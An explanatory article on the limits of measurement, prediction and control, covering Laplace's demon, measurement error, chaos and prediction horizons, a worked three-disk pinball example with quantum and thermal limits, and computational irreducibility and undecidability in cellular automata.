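# Limits of measurement and prediction for controlling the world by computation

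## Measuring, predicting and controlling: the basic ideas

The limits of measurement and prediction are the bounds on how well anyone, human or machine, can measure the present state of a physical or social system, forecast its later states and steer it towards a chosen one. Meteorologists, fusion engineers, drug chemists and economic planners all meet such bounds, though for different reasons. An instrument may be too coarse, a theory wrong, a computer too slow or a magnet too weak, and people may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast about themselves. Faster computers help with only some of these problems. Knowing which ones has become more important with the prospect of AI systems far more capable than any person, because some expectations about such systems rest on the idea that enough intelligence could predict, and so control, nearly anything.

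### Laplace's intelligence

The classic statement of that idea comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's *Essay on probabilities* of 1814. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at a single instant, and that can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and one formula would give it the whole future and past.

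Laplace took astronomy as his model for prediction. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace considered this prediction verified. He thought that a single molecule of air moves just as regularly as a planet, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

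The thought experiment assumes that measurement is exact and complete, the laws are exact, computation is unlimited, and the observer stands outside the system. Because influences can travel at the speed of light, determining what will happen on Earth over the next month requires measurements of everything within one light-month, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism*. The observer must be outside the system because otherwise it would also have to predict its own workings. *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, explicitly makes this assumption to avoid the problem of self-prediction. The assumption matters because, according to the encyclopedia entry, mathematicians have convincingly shown that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours, even an infinite one, could have the computing power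 to predict that world's actual future. Laplace himself wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described.

The passage also conflates determinism with predictability, which later writers have had to separate. Determinism means that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Predictability means that somebody can work out in advance what will happen. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, complain that even eminent philosophers such as Karl Popper confused the two, and insist that determinism concerns how nature behaves while predictability concerns what people can compute. Neither implies the other. Some fully deterministic systems cannot be forecast far ahead, and some chance processes are easy to forecast in bulk. For example, nobody can tell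 when a given radioactive atom will decay, but the decay rate of a gram of the material is very steady.

Observation cannot settle whether the world is deterministic, so a forecaster can leave the question open. Caprara and Vulpiani recount an argument by the physicist Nico van Kampen, who imagined a world of pure chance and a second world in which every event copies one that happened in the first a million years earlier. The second world follows a strict rule, but its inhabitants experience exactly what the inhabitants of the first did.

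### The control loop and its errors

People who control real systems have none of Laplace's four advantages. They measure the system, estimate its current state, predict where it is heading, act on it, and measure again, and errors enter at every step. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control engineering textbook, reduces this loop to sensing, computation and actuation, which means moving the system with a device such as a motor, valve or magnet.

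Measurement error is the difference between a measured value and the true one. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), splits it into two components. Random error varies unpredictably from one reading to the next, and averaging reduces it. The mean of a hundred independent readings typically has a tenth of the random error of a single reading. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. If a thermometer always reads half a degree high, the average of its readings will be half a degree high too. Only comparison with something outside, such as a better thermometer, can reveal the error. The quantity being measured may also lack a sharp definition. The guide's example is a steel bar about a metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest millimetre requires no further definition, but at the scale of a micrometre the length has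 no single value until someone states the temperature and pressure.

Reproducibility is the extent to which a repeated measurement or experiment gives the same result, in the same laboratory or in another. Changing the place, the operator and the measuring system makes the test more demanding, because one laboratory can repeat its own systematic error for years without noticing. Measurement error also limits how well any model can score. If the values in a test set are typically off by 0.3 units, a model that gave the true value every time would still miss them by about 0.3, and this lowest achievable error is called the noise floor.

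Instruments never cover the whole system, so estimating its current state means filling gaps. Weather services and others do this by data assimilation, in which they combine the model's latest forecast with new observations and give more weight to whichever they have more reason to trust. The estimate contains some error from both.

A prediction starts from this estimate, the initial conditions, and applies a model. Model error comes from wrong or missing rules in the model, as opposed to a wrong starting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes a "faithful model assumption" that scientists often leave unexamined. Under this assumption, the states a model can take correspond to the states the real system can take. Some departures from it are deliberate. Engineers modeling a river, for example, don't track each molecule. They use coarse-graining, which describes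 a system by averages or large-scale features and drops the fine detail, though that detail can matter later. The computer adds small errors by rounding numbers and dividing time and space into steps. More computing power shrinks these last errors and allows finer detail, but it does not supply unknown rules or missing measurements.

The action that follows may be too weak, too imprecise or too late. By the time a valve has turned, the state it was meant to correct has already changed.

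### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The effect of an error in the starting state depends on how the system changes that error over time. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell observed that in some phenomena a small error in the data leads only to a small error in the result, while others are unstable. A puck gliding over smooth ice is of the first kind. If someone measures its speed with an error of 1 millimetre per second, the forecast of its position will be 10 centimetres out after 100 seconds. If the speed measurement is a thousand times more precise, the forecast takes a thousand times longer to be that far out, which is 100,000 seconds, or more than a day.

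In a chaotic system, small differences in initial conditions grow exponentially, even though the rules are fixed. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this behaviour in a simple computer model of the weather. The average rate of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, written λ (lambda).

Caprara and Vulpiani illustrate it with one of the simplest chaotic rules, which repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If the number is written in binary, as a string of zeros and ones, each step moves the digits one place to the left and removes the leading one. Someone who knows the first twenty binary digits of the starting number has nineteen useful digits after one step and none after twenty, when the number could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule involves no chance, but the outcome now depends on digits that nobody measured. The error doubles at each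 step, so here λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step.

The general formula follows in three lines. An initial error δ₀ grows with time t as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, at a time T:

Δ = δ₀ · e^(λT)

Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

When Δ is as large as the system's ordinary range of variation, T is called the prediction horizon. After this time, a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The error cannot grow much beyond that range because the system stays within bounds.

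An invented example shows the effect of the logarithm. A bead drifts in a stirred dish 10 centimetres across, and λ is 0.5 per minute, so an error in the bead's position doubles about every 83 seconds. Once the error reaches 10 centimetres, a forecaster can say only that the bead is somewhere in the dish.

| Error in the starting position | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 9.2 minutes |
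| 1 micrometre | 23.0 minutes |
| 1 nanometre | 36.8 minutes |
| 1 picometre | 50.7 minutes |

Each row improves the measurement a thousandfold, and each improvement adds the same 13.8 minutes. In the last row, the bead's position is known to within much less than the width of an atom, yet the prediction still lasts less than an hour. Halving λ would double every prediction time in the table, which is why Boffetta and colleagues treat the horizon as basically a property of the system that depends only weakly on the observer's precision. Forecasters often use a rule of thumb, repeated in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), that meaningful prediction ends after two or three times 1/λ. According to the formula, this limit applies when the starting error is between roughly a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerance, and better instruments extend prediction beyond it, though slowly.

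The formula is a rough guide outside simple systems because it assumes very small errors and a single dominant growth rate. According to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon may be unrelated to the largest Lyapunov exponent in a system with many characteristic times, such as a turbulent fluid. Errors in small, fast eddies can grow quickly and then stop growing while they are still small, and the slower growth of errors in the large motions determines how long the forecast is useful. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces the single exponent with a growth rate that depends on the size of the error.

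### Uncertainty that better instruments remove, and uncertainty that stays

A limit is practical if a better instrument, model or computer would lift it, and intrinsic if none would. Both kinds of limit affect the bead's horizon. Measuring to the micrometre instead of the millimetre only takes better equipment. At smaller scales, thermal motion and quantum effects become important. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects visible motion in a surprisingly short time. No instrument can eliminate this uncertainty, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out knowing a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time.

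For most purposes it is more useful to ask what remains uncertain for a particular predictor. Suppose a shuffled pack of cards lies face down. A player who has seen none of them gives the ace of spades one chance in 52 of being on top, while someone who has peeked at the top card knows what it is. The player's uncertainty is irreducible in the sense used here, because no amount of reasoning can remove it given the measurements the player has. Statisticians often call such uncertainty aleatoric. It still depends on what the player can see, and a mirror that showed the top card's face would remove it. Laplace similarly thought that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. In this example, more computation corresponds to the player thinking harder, and more measurement corresponds to using the mirror.

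A task's skill ceiling is the best performance that any intelligence could reach with given measurements and means of action. Heninger and Johnson note that people may be close to this ceiling either because they already perform almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or because nobody can do the task well, as in forecasting a chaotic system far ahead.

The limit on prediction depends heavily on what is being forecast. Past its horizon, the doubling rule can't be used to predict the next number, but we can still predict that over a long run, from almost any starting point, the numbers will spread evenly between 0 and 1. The American Institute of Physics' *Chaos in the Atmosphere* (2024) recounts that meteorologists said something similar in the 1950s, that beyond a certain time they could predict only statistics, such as the probability of frost in a given month. Forecasters can also use an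 ensemble, a set of forecasts started from slightly different states, which falls between predicting the exact path and predicting the long-run average. They can be confident while the forecasts stay close together, and the spread shows how uncertain the outcome has become.

Even statistics cannot always be predicted reliably. Heninger and Johnson mention systems whose averages drift unpredictably, and others that settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. Human affairs add a difficulty unrelated to chaos. *The Cybernetic Prediction* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2021) summarises the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can predict events that depend heavily on knowledge still to be created, because that would mean foreseeing the effects of inventions that do not yet exist.

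### Control without long prediction

Heninger and Johnson conclude from the limits on prediction that intelligence becomes much less useful in a chaotic system, since one cannot plan using forecasts one does not have. This is right about plans fixed in advance but less clear about control in general, because much of control needs hardly any foresight. Prediction without control is also common. Clairaut, for example, could predict when the comet would come but could not affect it.

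Engineers call control by a plan fixed in advance open-loop control. A control textbook from Pearson defines an open-loop controller as one that uses no measurement of the thing it controls. A car with open-loop cruise control would set its throttle from a map of the road, and any unmapped slope or gust of wind would change its speed. Feedback control, or closed-loop control, means repeatedly acting, measuring the result and correcting. The car measures its speed and opens the throttle when it slows down, without needing to know whether a hill or a headwind slowed it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described feedback as control based on actual rather than expected performance. Rindzevičiūtė gives the example of a lift whose doors will not open unless the cabin is there.

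The stirred dish shows how different the two tasks can be. Suppose the water stands still at one spot, but a bead slightly to one side of it drifts away, its distance growing at the same rate of 0.5 per minute. Someone who places the bead to within a millimetre of the spot and then leaves it alone will have lost it in about nine minutes. If they instead measure its position every minute, with the same millimetre of error, and push it back each time, it will still be within 2 millimetres of the spot at the next push, and they can keep this up all day. This requires no better instrument and almost no computation, but it does require a steady supply of new measurements. By the argument of *Predictability in the large*, these must bring in information as fast as the growth of errors destroys it.

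Feedback usually includes a short prediction. FBSwiki describes a very common type of controller whose correction is the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the present error. The second is proportional to the error accumulated so far, and it removes any lasting offset. The third follows the error's current trend and so anticipates where the error will be a moment later. Sensitivity can also help with control, because a system that magnifies small errors magnifies small pushes too. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to use this in his programme for controlling the weather. However, a push is useful only if someone can calculate where it will lead or correct it when it goes wrong.

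Correction requires time, enough force to change the outcome, and another chance to act. A gunner cannot correct a shell in flight, and a ministry that learns the effect of a school reform fifteen years later is too late to help the children it affected. Delay can also lead to overcorrection. If hot water has to travel through a long pipe, a bather who turns the tap to hot and feels no change may turn it further and be scalded. Feedback also lets sensor errors into the system, which lecture notes from Lund University (2020) list as a drawback alongside instability. Random noise makes the controller produce needless adjustments, while systematic error is harder to notice. If the speedometer reads 5 kilometres an hour too high, cruise control will hold the car 5 kilometres an hour below the set speed for the whole journey, and no computation on the speedometer's readings alone would reveal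 the error.

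## Pinball: how a tiny error in position ruins a prediction

Pinball is a good first case because almost all the difficulty of predicting it comes from one source. The rules are simple, and a schoolchild could draw the ball's path with a ruler and compass. ChaosBook, a graduate textbook, introduces chaos with a simplified version of the game. Three equal disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed until it escapes. Heninger (2023), who co-wrote *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, used this version to calculate how many bounces any intelligence could predict, and got a limit of 12.

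Without the third disk, the game would not be chaotic, because neighbouring paths between two disks move apart and never come together again. With three disks, a ball that does not escape can go from one disk to either of the others, so there are 2 possible routes after one bounce, 4 after two and 4,096 after twelve, and a forecaster has to pick the right one.

### The geometry of one bounce

Suppose the ball approaches a disk of radius R along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. If b is zero, the ball comes straight back. Otherwise it strikes the disk off centre, at an angle θ to the perpendicular, and

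b = R sin θ

The ball leaves at the same angle on the other side of the perpendicular, so its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming one.

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel line, a tiny distance δb to one side. This distance stands for the error in the first ball's position: the player believes the ball is on one line when it is really on the other. The second ball strikes the disk at a slightly different angle. Differentiating the equation above relates the difference, δθ, to δb:

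δb = R cos θ · δθ

The two outgoing paths therefore differ in direction by 2δθ. If the next disk is at least a distance L away, the gap between the balls when they get there is at least

2L · δθ = (2L/R) · δb / cos θ ≥ (2L/R) · δb

The last step holds because cos θ is never more than 1. The new gap then takes the place of δb at the next disk, and so on. After N bounces, an initial error δb₀ has grown to

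δb_N ≥ (2L/R)^N · δb₀

The error grows because the disks are curved. Two balls on parallel paths stay parallel after bouncing off a flat wall, but a round disk sends them apart, and they spread more if the disk is small and the next one is far away. *Statistical Characterization of Erratic and Chaotic Processes through Their Extrema I. Thermodynamics* (Sonnenschein, 2026) gives an expression of the same form, ln(2L/R), as the approximate Lyapunov exponent of three-disk pinball, with time counted in bounces.

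### From an atom to the width of a disk

Heninger chose disks with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres between them, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. The starting error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom. At a factor of 5, it grows to 0.04 millimetres after 8 bounces, less than the width of most human hairs. It reaches 1 millimetre after 10 bounces, 5 millimetres after 11 and 2.4 centimetres after 12. The error is then larger than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

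More precise aim helps very little. Placing the ball ten times more precisely extends the prediction by ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, bounces. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about 3 bounces, and a millionfold improvement, to the diameter of an atom, adds fewer than 9 more. Computing power is hardly an obstacle. The computer needs about seven extra decimal digits for every ten bounces, and with those digits, a faster machine would only produce the same answer sooner.

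Twelve bounces is a high estimate for these disks, because Heninger assumes that the player knows the ball's velocity perfectly and leaves out the distance that already separated the two paths before each bounce. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) includes that distance in a similar calculation for billiard balls. Its growth factor, 1 + 2L/R, would be 6 here and would lower the limit to about 11 bounces.

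The ball in this game, however, is a point. A steel ball of 80 grams, the usual weight of a pinball, is about 2.7 centimetres across. It would have less than half as much room to travel between the disks, so its errors would grow more slowly. The figure of 12 applies only to the idealised board, and the calculation does not show that a real table must be harder to predict, as Heninger argues. That may well be true, though, given the bumpers, the slope and the ball's spin.

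Many launches are also easy to predict, because the ball leaves after a bounce or two. Bianchi, Firrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional chaos I*, varied the launch angle in a simulated three-disk game and recorded the direction in which the ball came out. The direction changed smoothly over some ranges of angle and erratically over others, where the ball stayed among the disks for a long time. When they magnified one of the erratic ranges, they found the same pattern of smooth and erratic stretches inside it, and again at each further magnification.

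### The quantum limit

Heninger acknowledges that flaws in the ball, the board and the launcher would in practice cause errors much larger than an atom, but maintains that even perfect engineering could not reduce the error below an atom's diameter. Heninger argues that, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely than that would make its velocity too uncertain. For an object as heavy as a pinball, this limit is too large by a factor of millions.

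According to the principle, the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Momentum is mass times velocity, so for the same uncertainty in position, a heavy object can have a much smaller uncertainty in velocity than a light one. The velocity of an electron confined to the width of an atom is uncertain by nearly 600 kilometres per second, which is why the principle matters so much inside atoms. For an 80-gram ball placed with the same precision, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. If the ball travels at 1 metre per second, it reaches the next disk in a twentieth of a second. By then, the uncertainty in its velocity has shifted it by about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, which is negligible even compared with the size of an atomic nucleus.

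The player can therefore afford to fix the position much more tightly, up to the point where the uncertainty in velocity starts to do as much harm as the uncertainty in position. Let a be the error in position, m the ball's mass and t the time to the first disk. The total error on arrival is then roughly

a + ħt/(2ma)

This total is smallest when its two terms are equal, at a = √(ħt/2m). For the 80-gram ball, it comes to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is less than a hundredth of the width of a proton and about ten million times smaller than Heninger's atom. Ten million is seven factors of ten, and each adds 1.4 bounces, so the limit rises from 12 bounces to about 22.

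Albrecht and Phillips used essentially the same formula to estimate how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty determines which ball takes part in the next one. Their estimate was 25 for bumper cars, whose errors grow fivefold per collision like those in Heninger's game. It was only 8 for billiards, because they assumed a ball travels a metre between collisions, and at that distance each collision multiplies the error by about 70.

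Heat would spoil the forecast well before the 22nd bounce. At room temperature, the random motion of molecules gives an 80-gram ball a stray velocity of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second. That shifts the ball by a tenth of an atom's diameter on its way to the first disk, which is enough to limit the forecast to about 13 bounces. Cooling the whole apparatus to a hundredth of its absolute temperature would reduce the stray velocity tenfold and add 1.4 bounces to the forecast. Heninger's figure is therefore close to the limit set by heat, though Heninger gives a different reason for it.

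Rough surfaces limit prediction even more. If the steel at the point of contact slopes by one part in a million more than the player's map of the disk shows, the ball reaches the next disk a ten-thousandth of a millimetre off course. That error is a thousand times the diameter of an atom and leaves fewer than eight predictable bounces.

Correcting the quantum claim changes the number but not the main argument, because each improvement in precision still adds only a few more predictable bounces. ChaosBook makes this argument without quantum mechanics, on the ground that nobody can specify a starting state to infinite precision. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, estimates that an error of 10⁻³⁵ metres in a billiard ball's position would make its direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. This distance is the Planck length, below which Palmer considers lengths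 inherently unknowable. Palmer also repeats the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make a billiard ball's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions.

Treating the ball as a quantum object from the start does not make it predictable either. In an appendix, Heninger replaces the ball with a wave packet, a small bundle of waves that gives the probability of finding the ball at each place. The centre of the packet follows the same path as an ordinary ball, but its width grows at the same rate as the error did, because the round disks spread reflected waves just as they spread neighbouring paths. A packet that starts as wide as an atom is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces and covers the whole board a bounce or two later. A packet with the smallest useful starting width would take about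 22 bounces to spread as far. After that, the theory gives a probability for nearly every place on the board, but does not predict where the ball will turn up. Heninger thinks that prediction is probably impossible, even for a superintelligence.

Averages, such as the share of balls still bouncing after ten collisions, remain predictable, as they do for the doubling rule. ChaosBook treats the rate at which balls escape as one of the quantities most worth calculating.

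### Expert players and the limit on skill

Heninger concludes, as in the essay with Johnson, that nobody can plan without forecasts and that chaos therefore limits anyone's skill. This is right for the idealised game, because the player acts only once. The obvious strategy, according to ChaosBook, is to shoot the ball along the line joining the centres of two disks. A perfect shot would bounce back and forth forever. But any error in the aim grows as before, so a player whose errors are the size of an atom can keep the ball on that line for about 12 bounces, and only luck can prolong the game after that.

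The writer Gwern Branwen objected that real pinball has flippers and that they change the conclusion entirely. Heninger's proof concerns a ball moving freely with no player, so in Branwen's view it doesn't limit the score. Branwen asked whether the conclusion would have been different if the limit had come out at 13, 120 or 1,200 bounces. If it would have been the same, the calculation had no bearing on the conclusion.

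Expert players rarely need to predict even a few free bounces. They catch the ball on a raised flipper, where it comes to rest, and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and leads back to the flippers. Each shot starts from a state the player knows, so errors don't build up from one shot to the next. According to Branwen, professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

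Heninger had already described this technique and took it as support for the ceiling, arguing that experts avoid the chaotic parts of the board because nobody can plan there, and get better only where the ball is predictable. Branwen drew the opposite lesson, that if players can score almost without limit while staying out of the chaotic region, being unable to predict what happens there barely hurts them. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay made a similar point, that an expert keeps the machine within a set of states where the next action can keep it in that set. In Branwen's more extreme example, someone chooses between an action that leads to complete chaos and one that earns the highest possible reward, and doesn't need to learn anything about the chaos to choose well.

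Branwen is right about the score, but that does not refute the claim about prediction. Experts cannot predict a long path among the disks any better than Heninger allows, and they succeed without doing so. Whether the limit on prediction also limits skill depends on the goal. Players can reach a high score by means they control, but they have no such means of making a free ball hit the left-hand disk on its thirtieth bounce, and practice would not help. Game designers can change how much depends on chance and how much on control. Older machines tend to send the ball among bumpers more often and leave more to chance, while newer ones have more ramps that return it to the player. Some ramps release extra balls after repeated use, and Heninger suspects that designers added this to bring the chaos back.

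It also depends on what the player is allowed to do. Someone who could reach in and guide the ball by hand could keep it among the disks indefinitely, because quick corrections can replace prediction. Branwen adds that a person who badly needed a high score could steer the ball with a magnet, or open the back of the machine and change its settings.

In its broader argument about superintelligence, AI Impacts makes a narrower claim about chaos and skill than Heninger does here. It claims that chaos severely limits how good predictions can be, and that many tasks require predictions. For any particular task, someone still has to show that success depends on a prediction that chaos rules out, and that no other approach avoids the need for it.

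## Cellular automata: exact knowledge without a shortcut

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells change together by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. A pinball forecast fails because it comes to depend on digits that nobody measured, but we can write down an automaton's starting state exactly and apply its rule without error. If its distant future is still hard to predict, the only possible obstacle is the amount of computation required.

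### A few steps by hand

The simplest automata have one row of cells, each 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Rule 30 works as follows. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes the value of its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Starting from a single 1, the first steps are:

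| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

At step 1, for example, the centre cell and both its neighbours are 1, so at step 2 the centre cell takes the opposite of 1, which is 0. The pattern has some regularity on the left, but the centre column looks random. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column does not start repeating in the first billion steps. Finding its nth value by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, so the millionth value takes about a trillion.

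Other rules have a shortcut. Under Rule 22, a cell becomes black when exactly one of the three cells made up of itself and its two neighbors is black. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the pattern that grows from a single black cell. After an even number of steps m, the number of black cells is 2ᵏ, where k is the number of ones in m/2 when written in binary. After a million steps, k is 7, so exactly 128 cells are black, and we can find this without computing any rows. Whether anything similar exists for Rule 30 is an open question.

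### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, called a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find its later states is to simulate or observe every step. Wolfram argued that a shortcut requires a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. No such computation exists for systems that are universal computers, because with the right starting state they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Wolfram regarded irreducibility as established for universal systems and suspected that it was also common among other automata and in physics generally.

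Mathematicians have proved something narrower. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that the definition is too strict taken literally, because a program could pass through slightly different states and still take just as long. The definition also has to concern a method that works for every n, since the fastest program for any single answer just prints it. Their firmest result concerns the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can imitate every other such machine. Nobody can speed it up across all its inputs by more than a factor that grows like the square of a logarithm, although particular runs may still have shortcuts.

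Of the 256 rules, Rule 110 has the best evidence of irreducibility. Under it, a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then proved that predicting it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), this means that even a very large number of parallel processors could not predict it drastically faster, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Even so, according to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), it remains to be rigorously proved that Rule 110 is irreducible in the strict sense.

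Much less is certain about Rule 30. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to several questions, including whether finding the nth centre cell always takes effort at least proportional to n. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a compact way to look up cells once the necessary representation has been built, but does not establish a minimum effort for finding a centre cell. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that the centre column never settles permanently on 0 or 1, but whether it eventually repeats a longer pattern remains open.

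The failure to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed that computing a digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to compute the nth digit without them, though the effort required is still at least proportional to n.

Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, it can be predicted with enough computation. The work of computing n steps grows as n², so a computer a thousand times faster can compute about 32 times as many steps in the same time. More computation therefore extends predictions of Rule 30 far more than better instruments extend forecasts of chaotic systems, where a thousandfold improvement in precision adds only a fixed amount of time.

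### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Some questions about cellular automata cannot be answered even with unlimited computing power. They derive from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that applies the procedure to any program it is given, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". Applied to itself, this second program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible.

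*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine stops. A method that could tell, for every starting row, whether the sequence ever appears would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists and the question is undecidable. Running the rule can confirm that the sequence appears, but a trillion steps without it don't show that it never will.

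*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) extended this to a single moving particle. The doubling rule only shifts digits, so someone who knew them all could predict the result after a million steps by looking a million places further along. Moore's systems shift the digits left or right and also change a few of them, depending on their values. Such systems can imitate a Turing machine, with the digits serving as its tape. A particle bouncing among a finite number of suitably curved mirrors can carry out the same steps, because the mirrors shift the digits by stretching or squeezing the range of possible positions.

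Whether the particle ever enters a certain region is then undecidable, even for someone who knows its starting position exactly. This is a stronger limit than chaos, where exact knowledge would remove the difficulty. There is also no general method for calculating averages in Moore's systems, such as the Lyapunov exponent or the escape rate, which ChaosBook recommends calculating for pinball. Neighbouring paths in these systems typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so fast error growth is not the cause of these limits. Moore conceded that the examples were somewhat contrived, but thought it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity could behave in an equally complex way.

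The proof depends on two idealisations, a position with infinitely many meaningful digits and a question with no time limit. If a particle in a box 10 centimetres across is located to within the width of an atom, its position has only about 30 meaningful binary digits in each direction, or 60 for the two coordinates that hold the tape. A tape of 60 digits has about 10¹⁸ possible states. Wolfram noted in 1985 that the fate of a finite automaton is always decidable, since it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. A time limit also makes the question decidable, because whether something happens within a million steps can be settled by running a million steps.

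Physicists disagree about how much this matters. Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) quotes Karl Svozil, who objects that nobody can have perfect knowledge of a state, and Moore, who thinks it solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists often use infinite idealisations, such as treating the ocean as a continuous fluid. The same article describes a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf that no general method can tell whether a quantum material has an energy gap above its lowest state. Physicists may still be able to work out the answer for a particular material, such as copper. For a forecaster with a particular system and a deadline, the time the computation takes is the more pressing limit.

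### Predicting the outline instead of every cell

A forecaster may not need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether coarse-graining could make complicated automata predictable. They replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell and looked for a new rule that would predict the blocks exactly. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result had to give the same answer as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

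They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If each block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow Rule 128. Under that rule, a black region loses one cell from each end at every step, so a forecaster can tell when it will vanish by measuring its width. Physics often works the same way. The path of a single air molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) notes, but the room's temperature remains predictable. Weather models also leave out individual molecules.

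This is a good reply to the idea that irreducibility makes science hopeless, but the examples are weaker than the general claim. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld considered proven irreducible, and they used a looser definition than Zwirn and Delahaye's. Its predictable version is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, so if a block counts as black only when it contains that sequence, every block is white after the first step. Rule 146 is a more useful example, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld also constructed an artificial automaton that combines Rule 110 with the predictable Rule 128, which shows that an irreducible system can have a simple and informative outline.

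Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that they could not simplify, possibly for lack of computing power. A longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the probability of finding a simpler description approaches 1 as the blocks get larger. Some averages are easy to guess even without a simpler description. Of the first billion cells in Rule 30's centre column, 500,025,038 are black, so "about half" is a safe forecast for the next billion, although nobody has proved that the proportion tends to exactly half. Coarse-graining makes some questions answerable, but they may not be the ones that matter to the forecaster. Neither coarse-graining nor these averages help someone who needs to know the colour of one particular cell.

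### Forecasters inside the system

So far the forecaster has been outside the automaton and has had no effect on it. But suppose a machine has a lamp and a screen that shows a forecast of whether the lamp will be on at noon. If the machine is wired to do the opposite of what the screen shows, every forecast shown will be wrong, even if the forecaster knows the wiring perfectly.

Izolda Takács (2025) traces the argument to Karl Popper's 1950 paper *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, in which Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Takács concludes that determinism contradicts itself, but that goes too far, because the machine follows a fixed rule throughout. A forecaster who knows what is on the screen can seal the correct answer in an envelope and be right every day. The argument rules out only a correct forecast that the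 machine receives in time to do something else. People who react to published forecasts create a milder version of the same problem.

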